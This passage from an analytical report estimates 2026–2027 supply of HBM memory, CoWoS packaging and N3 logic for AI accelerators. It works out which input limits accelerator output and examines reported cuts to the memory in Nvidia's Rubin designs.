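| SK hynix | 58% | 50% | 47% | 39% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 32% | 40% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20% | 21% |

A Samsung executive said in September that HBM uses about 20% of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity and will use nearly 30% in 2027, according to CNA's *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*. TrendForce's latest figures for wafer share are similar, at 23% in 2026 and almost 30% in 2027. HBM's share of DRAM bits is smaller, rising only from 9% to 13% in TrendForce's June forecast.

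Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands* cites projections that wafer supply will grow 12% a year in 2027 and 2028, with about half of the increase going to HBM. If HBM starts with 23 of 100 wafers and gets 6 of the 12 added in a year, its share rises to 29 of 112, or 26%. Reaching the projected 30% would take almost 11 of the 12 new wafers. HBM wafers would grow by 26% in the first case and 46% in the second, a large difference for anyone forecasting accelerators.

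### Expansion plans

SK hynix's main new source of HBM is its M15X plant in Cheongju, which Tech Times expected to start at 40,000 wafers a month and reach 80,000 in 2027. SK hynix (2026) said in October that M15X would reach its maximum capacity by the end of 2026. The company's Yongin plant will have six cleanrooms, each adding 60,000 wafers a month. The first receives equipment in February 2027, and the sixth should bring the plant to 360,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2030.

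With both plants, SK hynix's DRAM capacity would rise from 550,000 wafers to nearly 1 million by 2030 or 2031. About 200,000 of today's wafers come from Wuxi in China, where US export rules prevent the company from expanding or upgrading.

Samsung started 2026 with HBM capacity of about 170,000 wafers a month. It planned to add more by converting existing lines and expanding its P4 plant in Pyeongtaek, TrendForce reported. Samsung has little room to make more HBM in 2026, according to ZDNet Korea, because its newest DRAM process, which it uses for HBM4, will have a capacity of only 130,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, and HBM already takes up most of that. Samsung's next plant, P5, opens in 2028, and the company wants to open its first Yongin plant in the second half of 2029.

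Micron had capacity for 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025 and is roughly doubling that at its plants in Taiwan and Singapore. It is also building in Idaho and New York and expanding in Hiroshima, according to The Korea Herald's *Memory giants race to expand AI chip capacity*.

Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that Counterpoint expects industry-wide DRAM capacity to grow by 50% from 2026 to 2028. That is about 22% a year, much faster than the 12% projected for wafers but close to the 24% growth in DRAM bits that TrendForce expects in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027科技產業大預測／DRAM 供給緊張延續 產品開發傾向高頻寬方案*. Counterpoint's figure therefore seems to measure growth in bits, which includes the gain from fitting more memory on each wafer. It does not imply 50% more wafers or 50% more HBM.

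### Why a new plant takes years

A maker that decides today to build on a new site gets no HBM from it for at least two years, and often longer:

1. It secures the land and permits. In Pyeongtaek, even a change to an approved project often takes three to four months to clear, a city official told Lee.
2. It builds the shell. Samsung broke ground on P5 in November 2025 and expects to start operating it in 2028. A memory plant costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS.
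3. It fits out the cleanrooms, usually in phases, so that the first can start production while work continues on the others.
4. It installs the equipment. Lead times are long, as TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026) notes, and suppliers told the Korean publication The Elec that one late type of machine could stall an entire phase at Yongin.
5. It runs trial wafers and adjusts the process until enough dies work.
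6. It stacks the dies and gets customers' approval. SK hynix's problems with HBM4 signals in 2026 pushed full production back to the third quarter, even though it already had the wafers.

Makers can add capacity sooner by converting a line or equipping an empty cleanroom, and most of the extra HBM in 2026 and 2027 comes from doing this. More spending helps less with the later steps. Clark Tseng of the industry association SEMI said in early 2026 that the constraint was shifting from wafers to yield, packaging and customer approval, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung touts strong HBM4 response as AI memory race sizzles*.

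Memory makers can also slow their expansion. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that SK hynix is building the factory shells at Yongin and other sites early but will install equipment according to demand. Some of its suppliers are wary because it shared spending plans with them in 2022 and then sharply cut its equipment orders that autumn. The plan for 1 million wafers in 2030 therefore depends on demand and is not a firm commitment.

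### How much CXMT could add

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, has started producing HBM3E and plans to expand in 2027, according to a report by The Information that the analyst Gray cites in the newsletter ChinaTalk. HBM3E is two generations behind the HBM4E samples that the Korean makers ship. CXMT's share of the ordinary DRAM market rose from 3% in early 2025 to 10% in the second quarter of 2026.

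Suppose CXMT makes 10% of the world's DRAM bits, or about 5 billion gigabytes a year, and moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM. If a wafer of HBM yields a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, CXMT would make about 350 million gigabytes of HBM, or 5% of likely world output in 2027. Even this is optimistic, because a fifth is about the share that the three established makers have reached, and CXMT's first HBM yields will probably be worse than theirs. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* of 17 June 2026 reports that US limits on equipment imports are still CXMT's main bottleneck and that its new plants will start with DDR5.

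CXMT's HBM would matter more inside China. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before US export controls closed that market. Chinese accelerator designers have few other sources, so they would probably buy whatever CXMT makes.

### Forecasts of scarcity

SK hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. Samsung said in July that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

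All three companies benefit if buyers believe their forecasts of a shortage. On the call where Samsung forecast the shortage, it also described moving 60–70% of its capacity into multi-year contracts. A customer who expects scarcity until 2030 is more likely to sign for five years and pay part of the price upfront. Forecasts of scarcity also help the companies raise money, and SK hynix raised $26.5 billion from its Nasdaq listing in 2026.

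Most outside forecasts stop earlier. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (3 June 2026) forecasts that undersupply will last until new wafer capacity arrives after the second half of 2028. Hindustan Times reports, without naming a forecaster, that the shortage should last at least until new plants open in 2028. Epoch AI, which sells no memory, expects the memory bottleneck to continue through 2027.

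Some forecasters expect the market to turn earlier or more sharply. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a Korean report in which experts predicted a flood of supply in 2029, and the head of the computer maker Acer, who thinks prices could level off in 2027 as cheap Chinese memory arrives. Acer buys memory, so it would gain if suppliers and other buyers expected prices to stop rising.

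Commercial research firms have interests too, because they sell their forecasts to the industry. Their estimates also depend partly on what makers tell them or announce. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung based its October forecast of tight supply in 2028 on research firms' opinions. Because these forecasts are not independent, agreement between Samsung and the firms is weaker evidence than it looks.

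Forecasters can also miss a turn in the market. In November 2018 the trade body WSTS predicted that memory revenue would fall by 0.3% in 2019, but it fell by 32.6%.

The case for tight supply is strong for 2027, because memory makers can hardly speed up their construction and equipment schedules now, and fairly good for 2028. The forecast of tight supply in 2029 and 2030 depends much more on demand, and most of its support comes from companies that sell memory. Their building plans are a reason to doubt it, since SK hynix alone could add capacity for more than 400,000 DRAM wafers a month by then.

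### Likely output in 2026 and 2027

Shipment forecasts are a better starting point than wafer capacity. ZDNet Korea's figures for Samsung and SK hynix add up to 31 billion gigabits in 2026. If Micron supplies a fifth of the market, the total is 39 billion gigabits, or 4.8 billion gigabytes. Digital Citizen labels its forecasts for the two Korean makers in both years as gigabytes, but they make sense only as gigabits.

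HBM output can also be estimated from revenue. Goldman Sachs forecast in August that HBM sales would reach $116.3 billion in 2027 at $17 per gigabyte, with demand up 76%, according to Money Today's *HBM and foundry prices also rise.. Samsung Electronics' semiconductor 'double boost'* (2026). Dividing sales by price gives 6.8 billion gigabytes in 2027, and the 76% growth implies 3.9 billion in 2026. TrendForce's newer price works out to about $30 per gigabyte, but dividing Goldman's older sales forecast by that price would greatly understate 2027 output.

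TrendForce's growth rates allow a further check. Samsung and SK hynix shipped about 16 billion gigabits of HBM in 2025. If Micron again had a fifth of the market, the total was about 2.5 billion gigabytes. TrendForce expected growth above 70% in 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. For 2027, if HBM's share of DRAM bits rises from 9% to 13% and total DRAM bits grow 24%, HBM bits will grow about 79%.

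| Basis of estimate | 2026 (billion GB) | 2027 (billion GB) |
|---|---|---|
| ZDNet Korea's shipments, plus Micron | 4.8 | |
| Digital Citizen's shipments, plus Micron | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Goldman Sachs's sales and price | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 2025 shipments and TrendForce's growth rates | 4.3 | 7.6 |

Korean export data suggest that the higher figures for 2026 are more accurate. The investment firm Bernstein used the data to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Adding Micron, which has a fifth of the market, and assuming an average price of $1.67 to $2.05 per gigabit, the three companies' output comes to 1.2 to 1.5 billion gigabytes for the quarter. Output was lower earlier in the year, so this is consistent with an annual total somewhat under 5 billion gigabytes.

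A reasonable range for 2026 is 4 to 5 billion gigabytes, with a best estimate of 4.7 billion. For 2027 it is 6 to 8 billion, with a best estimate of 6.9 billion. The low end for 2027 assumes that only half of the new wafers go to HBM and that each wafer yields no more memory than before, while the high end requires growth close to TrendForce's 79%. In 36 GB stacks, that is about 110 to 140 million in 2026 and 170 to 220 million in 2027.

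## Finding which component limits accelerator output

An accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. The number that the industry can build is therefore the smallest of three quantities:

accelerators built = min(logic supply ÷ logic per chip, HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip, packaging supply ÷ packaging per chip)

If there is enough logic for 12 accelerators, HBM for 10 and packaging for 11, the industry can build 10. With 10% more HBM it could build 11, but HBM beyond that would not raise output, because packaging would then be the limit. HBM can therefore be the binding constraint even if it is only slightly scarcer than the next input.

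The amounts per chip include parts lost in failed packages, so if 98% of packages work, each finished accelerator uses about 2% more of each part. The amounts are also averages over all designs in production, so they change with the mix of designs.

### Inputs the rule leaves out

The package sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the server. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and the additional capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028.

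Testing may also limit accelerator output, because newer chips take longer to test. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the older Hopper generation, and that Rubin could take seven times as long as Hopper. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed a shortage of testers in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

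Either input could be added to the rule as another term, such as available tester hours divided by the tester hours each chip needs. But nobody publishes the totals, so estimates from the three main inputs may be too high. The rule also covers only the production of finished accelerators, and leaves out servers, networking and electric power.

### Packaging, then memory, in 2024 and 2025

The best public data come from Epoch AI, which estimates what share of the world's supply of each input went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest US AI chip designers. It starts with quarterly chip sales, adds unsold stock, and shifts production eight weeks earlier for memory and packaging and ten weeks earlier for logic. It then multiplies the number of chips by the amount of each input per chip and divides by the world supply of that input.

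| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Epoch AI concludes that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory replaced it during 2025. TSMC had quickly expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity, while designers moved to chips with much more memory. The four companies used only about 11% of leading-edge logic. Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint because AI companies could get more of it by outbidding phone and PC makers.

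The two columns measure supply differently, which weakens the comparison. Epoch AI measures packaging supply as capacity, so an idle production line lowers the designers' share. It measures HBM supply as the value of HBM sold, which excludes unused capacity. If the memory makers had been running at half speed, the four designers could still have bought 97% of what was sold. The case for a memory bottleneck therefore also depends on reports that the makers had sold out, and those reports come partly from the makers themselves.

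The quarterly estimates are also less certain than the annual totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives 90% ranges from 10,000 simulations that vary the yields, prices and other inputs. For 2025 as a whole, the four designers' estimated demand exceeded total HBM supply in about 5% of simulations and total CoWoS supply in almost none. Much of the 97% for the fourth quarter depends on when Nvidia built its year-end stock. A separate annual estimate by Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of CoWoS in 2025 at over 90%, compared with 87% in the quarterly model.

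Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component costs also rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15% and logic's stayed at 13–14%. Allowing for uncertainty in HBM's own cost, its share was 48–56% in early 2024 and 60–67% in late 2025. Total component spending grew from $22 billion to $52 billion a year, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase.

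Memory's share of an accelerator's cost helps in judging how much a rise in memory prices adds to the accelerator's price. A high share doesn't show that memory limits output, because a shortage of a $2 part can stop production while more expensive parts are plentiful.

### Conflicting accounts of 2026

Epoch AI's figures end with 2025, and as of June 2026 the changelog in its *AI Chip Components Documentation* listed only the initial release. Evidence for 2026 therefore has to come from industry sources, which disagree.

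Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argue in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written in March for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the main limits are memory and N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre processes. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their accelerators to N3 at about the same time. In their model, AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They describe CoWoS as tight but easing.

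Four months later Wei told investors that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He also called the gap between supply and demand for advanced logic very big. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of all three. By October TSMC was promising enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), but Wei still saw a large overall gap between AI demand and supply (UDN, *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產*, 2026).

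TSMC benefits when customers think supply is scarce, just as the memory makers do. Wei's remark about packaging is still fairly good evidence, because he made it while welcoming Intel, a competitor, as an alternative for TSMC's customers. A company with spare packaging lines would have little reason to do that.

It is also unsurprising that several inputs are tight at once, since no input gets far ahead of the others when suppliers plan each one around the rest. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around its supply of N3 wafers, because packaging lines would sit idle without wafers to package. Wei said that TSMC also checks customers' data centre sites to make sure its chips will not sit in storage.

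### How much packaging there will be in 2027

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. TrendForce, as cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which reproduces a DIGITIMES report, gives 70,000 for 2025 and more than 130,000 for the end of 2026. For 2027 it gives a minimum of 200,000, with optimists expecting 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year. The lowest estimate for the end of 2027 is 180,000, from an analyst quoted in UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*.

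The two figures for 2026 may describe the same expansion. A steady rise from 70,000 to 130,000 a month over the year gives an average of 100,000, which is close to TrendForce's 106,000 if that is an annual average. If TrendForce's figure is for the end of the year, the sources disagree.

Capacity at the end of a year overstates what a growing factory made during it. Epoch AI assumes steady growth between year-ends, and the same assumption gives these totals for 2027:

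| End of 2026 (wafers a month) | End of 2027 (wafers a month) | Output in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 106,000 | 200,000 | 1.84 million wafers |
| 130,000 | 200,000 | 1.98 million |
| 106,000 | 227,000 | 2.00 million |
| 130,000 | 227,000 | 2.14 million |

DIGITIMES forecasts 2027 demand for TSMC's CoWoS at 2.165 million wafers, or about 180,000 a month, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. This is slightly more than the highest total in the table. DIGITIMES also forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end AI accelerators, of which TSMC would package 85.8%, or 22.3 million.

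Dividing 22.3 million accelerators by 2.165 million wafers gives an average of 10.3 accelerators per wafer. Some of the wafers will carry server processors, so a wafer used only for accelerators probably holds more, but the average holds as long as the mix stays the same. At this ratio, TSMC can package 18.9 to 22.1 million accelerators, based on the totals in the table. Adding the 3.7 million that DIGITIMES expects other companies to package gives a packaging limit of 22.6 to 25.8 million.

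If 200,000 and 227,000 are averages for all of 2027, the limit rises to between 28 and 32 million. That seems unlikely. To average 227,000 after starting the year at 130,000, TSMC would have to reach about 324,000 a month by December, far above even the optimists' figure.

### Comparing memory with packaging

The estimate of HBM output for 2027 was 6 to 8 billion gigabytes, most likely 6.9 billion. Converting this into a number of accelerators requires the average memory per accelerator. DIGITIMES expects 54.6% of the year's accelerators to use CoWoS-L, the version of CoWoS that Nvidia adopted for Blackwell. If those accelerators carry 288 GB each, like Rubin, and the rest average 192 GB, like Nvidia's B200, the overall average is 244 GB. The 192 GB figure is an assumption, so the table also shows a lower and a higher overall average.

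| HBM output in 2027 | At 200 GB per chip | At 244 GB | At 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 billion GB | 30.0 million chips | 24.6 million | 20.8 million |
| 6.9 billion GB | 34.5 million | 28.3 million | 24.0 million |
| 8.0 billion GB | 40.0 million | 32.8 million | 27.8 million |

At 200 GB per chip, packaging runs out before memory in every case. At 244 GB, memory is the limit only if HBM output is near the bottom of its range and packaging is near the top. At 288 GB, either could be the limit, because the best estimate of HBM output would supply a number of chips in the middle of the packaging range. If HBM output is 6.9 billion gigabytes, memory becomes the limit once the average chip carries more than 267 to 305 GB, depending on the packaging estimate.

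These figures assume that all HBM goes into high-end accelerators. In the third quarter of 2025, about 8% went to other buyers or into stocks that Epoch AI did not count. The same share in 2027 would reduce 28.3 million chips to 26 million, the number DIGITIMES forecasts. These estimates are therefore too close to show whether memory or packaging limits accelerator output.

The amount of HBM per CoWoS wafer compares memory supply with packaging supply without depending on the number of chips. HBM output in 2025 was about 2.5 billion GB, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 640,000 CoWoS wafers that year, which works out to 3,900 GB per wafer. The ratio is about the same for 2026, with 4.7 billion GB of HBM and 1.2 million wafers. In 2027 it falls to between 3,200 and 3,750 GB because packaging is growing faster than memory.

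On its own, this would make memory the tighter input. But packages are getting larger, which uses more packaging capacity. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* gives their sizes in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a machine can print in one step, 858 square millimetres. TSMC's current 5.5-reticle packages hold up to 12 HBM stacks. The 9.5-reticle packages planned for 2027 also hold 12, so the packaging area per stack rises by 73%.

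### The logic limit

Logic is the hardest of the three to estimate. Epoch AI does it by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, and 3-nanometre (N3) chips made up 33% of its wafer revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). If wafers again brought in about 85% of total revenue, as in late 2025, N3 revenue was about $13.1 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, TSMC would have sold about 650,000 N3 wafers in the quarter, up from 400,000 in late 2025. The true number is lower if the average price has risen.

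TSMC can add little more 3-nanometre (N3) capacity in 2027. Its second Arizona plant starts production in the third quarter, and plants in Tainan and Japan follow in 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Until then, most of the growth has to come from converting 5-nanometre equipment and running existing lines harder. At its late-2026 rate, TSMC would make 2.6 million N3 wafers in 2027. If AI takes 86% of them, as Chiam and colleagues expect, it gets 2.2 million.

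The number of accelerators per wafer is even less certain. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the year's smartphone wafers, about 109,000, to AI would yield 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. That is roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. The resulting limit for 2027 is 14 million chips if all are Rubins and 31 million if all are TPUs.

The Rubin figure looks low. About 60 dies of the maximum printable size fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI assumes yields of 50–85% for advanced logic. Each Rubin has two compute dies, so a wafer should supply 15 to 25 Rubins. Chiam and colleagues may be allowing for the N3 wafers that go into each system's server processors and network switches, or for poor early yields. Depending on the explanation, logic could be the tightest input in 2027 or be in comfortable supply.

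### Evidence from buyers and designers

Since the three ranges overlap, it helps to look at how companies behave. If memory is the limit, other components should have idle capacity or unused stock. There was some sign of this in late 2025, when about 16% of CoWoS capacity did not go to the four main designers. Not all of that capacity was idle, and some of it was the wrong kind. Epoch AI cites reports that stocks of CoWoS-S, an older version, built up while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

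Nvidia had little unpackaged HBM in January 2026, when it held $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and assumes that about half of the GPU raw materials were HBM, which implies around $1.4 billion of HBM, or 12 days of world HBM sales. If Nvidia had been waiting mainly for packaging, it would probably have accumulated more. For late 2026, the test doesn't clearly identify the limiting component, because no supplier reports spare capacity.

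Buyers also show which components they fear running out of when they pay to expand supply. Epoch AI reports that customers offered to finance production lines for SK hynix and the lithography machines for those lines. Nvidia's November announcement covers substrates and packaging, including more capacity at the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL. So buyers expect shortages of several components. Much of the new substrate capacity arrives only in 2028, so the deal is better evidence of Nvidia's expectations for that year than of its present limits. Nvidia also has a reason to publicise such deals, since they reassure investors that it can keep growing.

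Chip designers' choices suggest that memory is scarcer than packaging. A company short of packaging would want as much memory as possible in each package. Nvidia instead plans to use 8-high HBM4, which cuts the memory in an eight-stack package from 288 to 192 GB but requires just as much packaging. It has also reportedly reduced the memory planned for Rubin Ultra. Shorter stacks are also easier to make, so scarcity may not be the only reason.

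Designers are also reducing their reliance on TSMC's CoWoS, mainly by using other packaging suppliers. DIGITIMES expects some of Amazon's Trainium 3 chips to use Intel's EMIB in the first half of 2027, followed by Google's TPU v9 a year later. AMD and Nvidia are moving the packaging of some server processors to ASE and Amkor, whose CoWoS-like output should reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026. This leaves more of TSMC's packaging capacity for accelerators. HBM buyers have no comparable alternative, because all three established makers are sold out.

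Prices also suggest that memory is the limiting component. At TrendForce's HBM prices, the memory in a Rubin would cost about $3,800 in 2026 and $8,500 in 2027. If ten chips fit on a packaging wafer priced at $17,000, packaging costs about $1,700 per chip, and the reported 20% increase would add $340. A 10% increase in N3 wafer prices, the top of the range that Tom's Hardware reports for most orders, would add about $110 per chip at 18 Rubins per wafer.

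However, this comparison exaggerates the difference in scarcity. Wei said that TSMC avoids sudden price increases because its customers have to survive them, and joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's was 67.7%. TSMC rations scarce capacity largely by allocating it among customers instead of raising prices, so its prices can stay moderate during a severe shortage. HBM prices also rise when DDR5 becomes more profitable, even if accelerator makers need no more memory.

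### Whether more memory alone would add chips

If packaging and N3 logic are also tight, extra HBM may add very few accelerators. Increasing one input at a time can test this. The table uses 24.2 million, the middle of the packaging range, and leaves out logic.

| HBM output and memory per chip | Accelerators built | With 10% more HBM | With 10% more packaging | With 10% more of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
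| 6.0 billion GB, 288 GB | 20.8 million | 22.9 million | 20.8 million | 22.9 million |
| 6.9 billion GB, 288 GB | 24.0 million | 24.2 million | 24.0 million | 26.4 million |
| 6.9 billion GB, 244 GB | 24.2 million | 24.2 million | 26.6 million | 26.6 million |

The objection is right in two of the three cases. In the middle row, memory limits output, but 10% more HBM adds less than 1% because packaging becomes the limit almost immediately. A logic shortage would reduce the gains further. Anyone who claims that a new HBM plant will lead to a given number of additional accelerators has to show that packaging and logic capacity will grow with it.

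The same reasoning applies to the other inputs. The 0.7 million extra Rubins that Chiam and colleagues get from smartphone wafers would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, or 4% of 2026 output. They note that freeing logic capacity would lead customers to seek more memory. Their figures also imply HBM demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026, somewhat less than the 4.7 billion that makers are likely to produce. Their forecast dates from March and probably already assumes that N3 limits the number of chips, but it suggests that memory was not the only limit this year.

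The objection weakens over a longer period because packaging capacity can grow faster than memory capacity. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), while an HBM plant on a new site takes more than two years. TSMC originally planned 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2026 and is now expected to exceed 130,000. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports a forecast of 260,000 a month for the end of 2028, and reports that Intel's EMIB-T could add the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028.

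Some of that growth may come late, because large packages are hard to make and TSMC's customers are not sure that Intel can deliver enough. When an analyst asked Wei in October whether TSMC would help customers whose EMIB-T supply fell short, he indicated that it would (Asianet Newsable, *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*). Even so, a packaging limit in early 2027 would probably ease before a memory limit did. Logic capacity is slower to expand, and by 2027 AI companies will already have taken most of the N3 wafers that phone makers could give up.

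More HBM would also be useful in a year when packaging or logic limits the number of accelerators. If the industry can package 24.2 million accelerators, 6.9 billion gigabytes of HBM allows an average of 285 GB in each, and 10% more HBM would allow 314 GB. Designers can respond to a memory shortage by putting less memory in each accelerator, and then the number of accelerators may not fall.

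## Allowing for chips and software that need less memory

Chip designers tend to put less memory in each accelerator when HBM is scarce. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia and several cloud companies are considering smaller amounts for their next chips. Forecasts that rely on announced designs can therefore be far off. For example, SemiAnalysis assumed that each Nvidia Rubin Ultra would carry 1 TB when it forecast HBM demand for 2027, but Nvidia has since reportedly tested versions with 192 GB.

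### Moving from 12-high to 8-high stacks

With 9,600 good DRAM dies, which hold 28,800 GB in total, a maker can build 800 12-high stacks, enough for 100 Rubins with eight stacks each. If it builds 8-high stacks instead, it gets 1,200, enough for 150 Rubins. Each of those Rubins has 192 GB instead of 288 GB, because an 8-high stack holds 24 GB instead of 36 GB.

The real gain may be slightly larger, since a shorter stack has fewer bonds that can fail. If each bond succeeds 98.5% of the time, 89% of 8-high stacks work, compared with 83% of 12-high ones, and the same dies yield 1.59 times as many working stacks. But every extra stack needs its own base die and more assembly work. SK hynix said in October that its production plans already allow for this (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). TrendForce expects 8-high stacks to cost 10–20% more per gigabyte because each base die serves less memory (박,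 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*).

Bandwidth stays at 19.2 TB/s if the shorter stacks run at the same speed, because stack height does not change the number of data connections. The table applies this to the earlier serving example, Llama 3.1 70B with one-byte numbers and requests of 8,000 tokens.

| | 100 Rubins with 288 GB | 150 Rubins with 192 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Requests held by each accelerator | 144 | 78 |
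| Tokens per second for each user | 74 | 111 |
| Tokens per second from each accelerator | 10,700 | 8,700 |
| Tokens per second from all of them | 1.07 million | 1.30 million |

Each accelerator produces 19% less, but there are 50% more of them, so total output rises by 22%. The result is much worse when the weights fill most of the memory. With 140 GB of weights on each chip, the version with less memory could hold only 25 requests instead of 90, and 150 of those chips would produce 38% less than 100 of the larger-memory ones.

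Operators would avoid that loss by splitting the model over more chips. Three 192 GB accelerators have as much memory as two 288 GB ones but 1.5 times the bandwidth, so they could generate up to 1.5 times as many tokens in the same time, though exchanging results between chips would reduce the gain. Li (2026) notes in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that cloud providers may have to rethink how many GPUs they need for large models. Large-batch training would benefit most from chips with less memory, since it depends mainly on arithmetic. The 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier training example would need at least 34 of the 192 GB chips instead of 23 of the 288 GB ones, still far fewer than a large run uses.

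The extra accelerators also need packaging, logic dies and electricity. The middle estimate of packaging capacity for 2027 was 24.2 million accelerators. HBM output of 6.9 billion gigabytes would supply 24.0 million accelerators at 288 GB each. Cutting them all to 192 GB would add only about 200,000 accelerators before packaging ran out, and a third of the HBM would go unused. Output of 6.0 billion gigabytes would supply 20.8 million accelerators at 288 GB, and using 8-high stacks in about 42% of accelerators would raise the total to the packaging limit.

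In August, TrendForce forecast that HBM shipments would grow 50–60% in 2027, compared with the roughly 79% implied by its June figures. The lower forecast makes the top of the 6 to 8 billion range less likely.

### What Nvidia has published and what others report

Nvidia has announced a Rubin Ultra with far more memory than Rubin. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, introduced it in 2025 with 1 TB of HBM4E in 16 stacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Reportedly Weighs Lower-Memory Rubin Ultra GPU Designs To Ease HBM Bottleneck*. Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* reports that the hardware Nvidia showed in March 2026 had four compute dies per package and the same 1 TB.

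The smaller figures all come from analysts and the press. In June, TrendForce's price-data service DRAMeXchange expected 384 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* cites an August report by The Information of tests of versions with 192 and 256 GB, some with fewer than 16 stacks. TrendForce reported the same week that Nvidia was comparing four kinds of stack and had not chosen one. The table shows how much memory each would provide, assuming eight stacks and 4 GB per HBM4E die.

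| Stack | Capacity per stack | Capacity of eight | DRAM dies in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4E, 12-high | 48 GB | 384 GB | 96 |
| HBM4, 12-high | 36 GB | 288 GB | 96 |
| HBM4E, 8-high | 32 GB | 256 GB | 64 |
| HBM4, 8-high | 24 GB | 192 GB | 64 |

The totals include all three reported figures, which suggests that the plan had already shrunk from 16 stacks to eight by June. If the package also has two compute dies instead of four, memory per compute die falls from 256 GB to 96 GB in the smallest version. That is still a large cut, by a factor of about 2.7, but memory per package falls by a factor of about 5.3, from 1 TB to 192 GB. According to a commentary on UDN, the smaller design would let Nvidia make about five times as many chips from the same memory. Making that many would take several times as much packaging and probably more than twice as much logic.

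The choice between HBM4 and HBM4E affects bandwidth, unlike the choice of stack height. TrendForce expects 14 to 16 gigabits per second on each connection with HBM4E and 11 to 12 with improved HBM4. Eight stacks would then provide 29 to 33 TB/s with HBM4E, compared with 23 to 25 TB/s with improved HBM4.

Nvidia still lists 288 GB for the current Rubin. In August, Wang reported that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK hynix to raise the share of 8-high stacks (*Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, 2026). In September, Wang reported a similar move for Rubin Ultra (*Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, 2026). DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese publication that ran both articles, then reported in October that most Rubin products would keep 12-high stacks, according to iXBT's *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?*.

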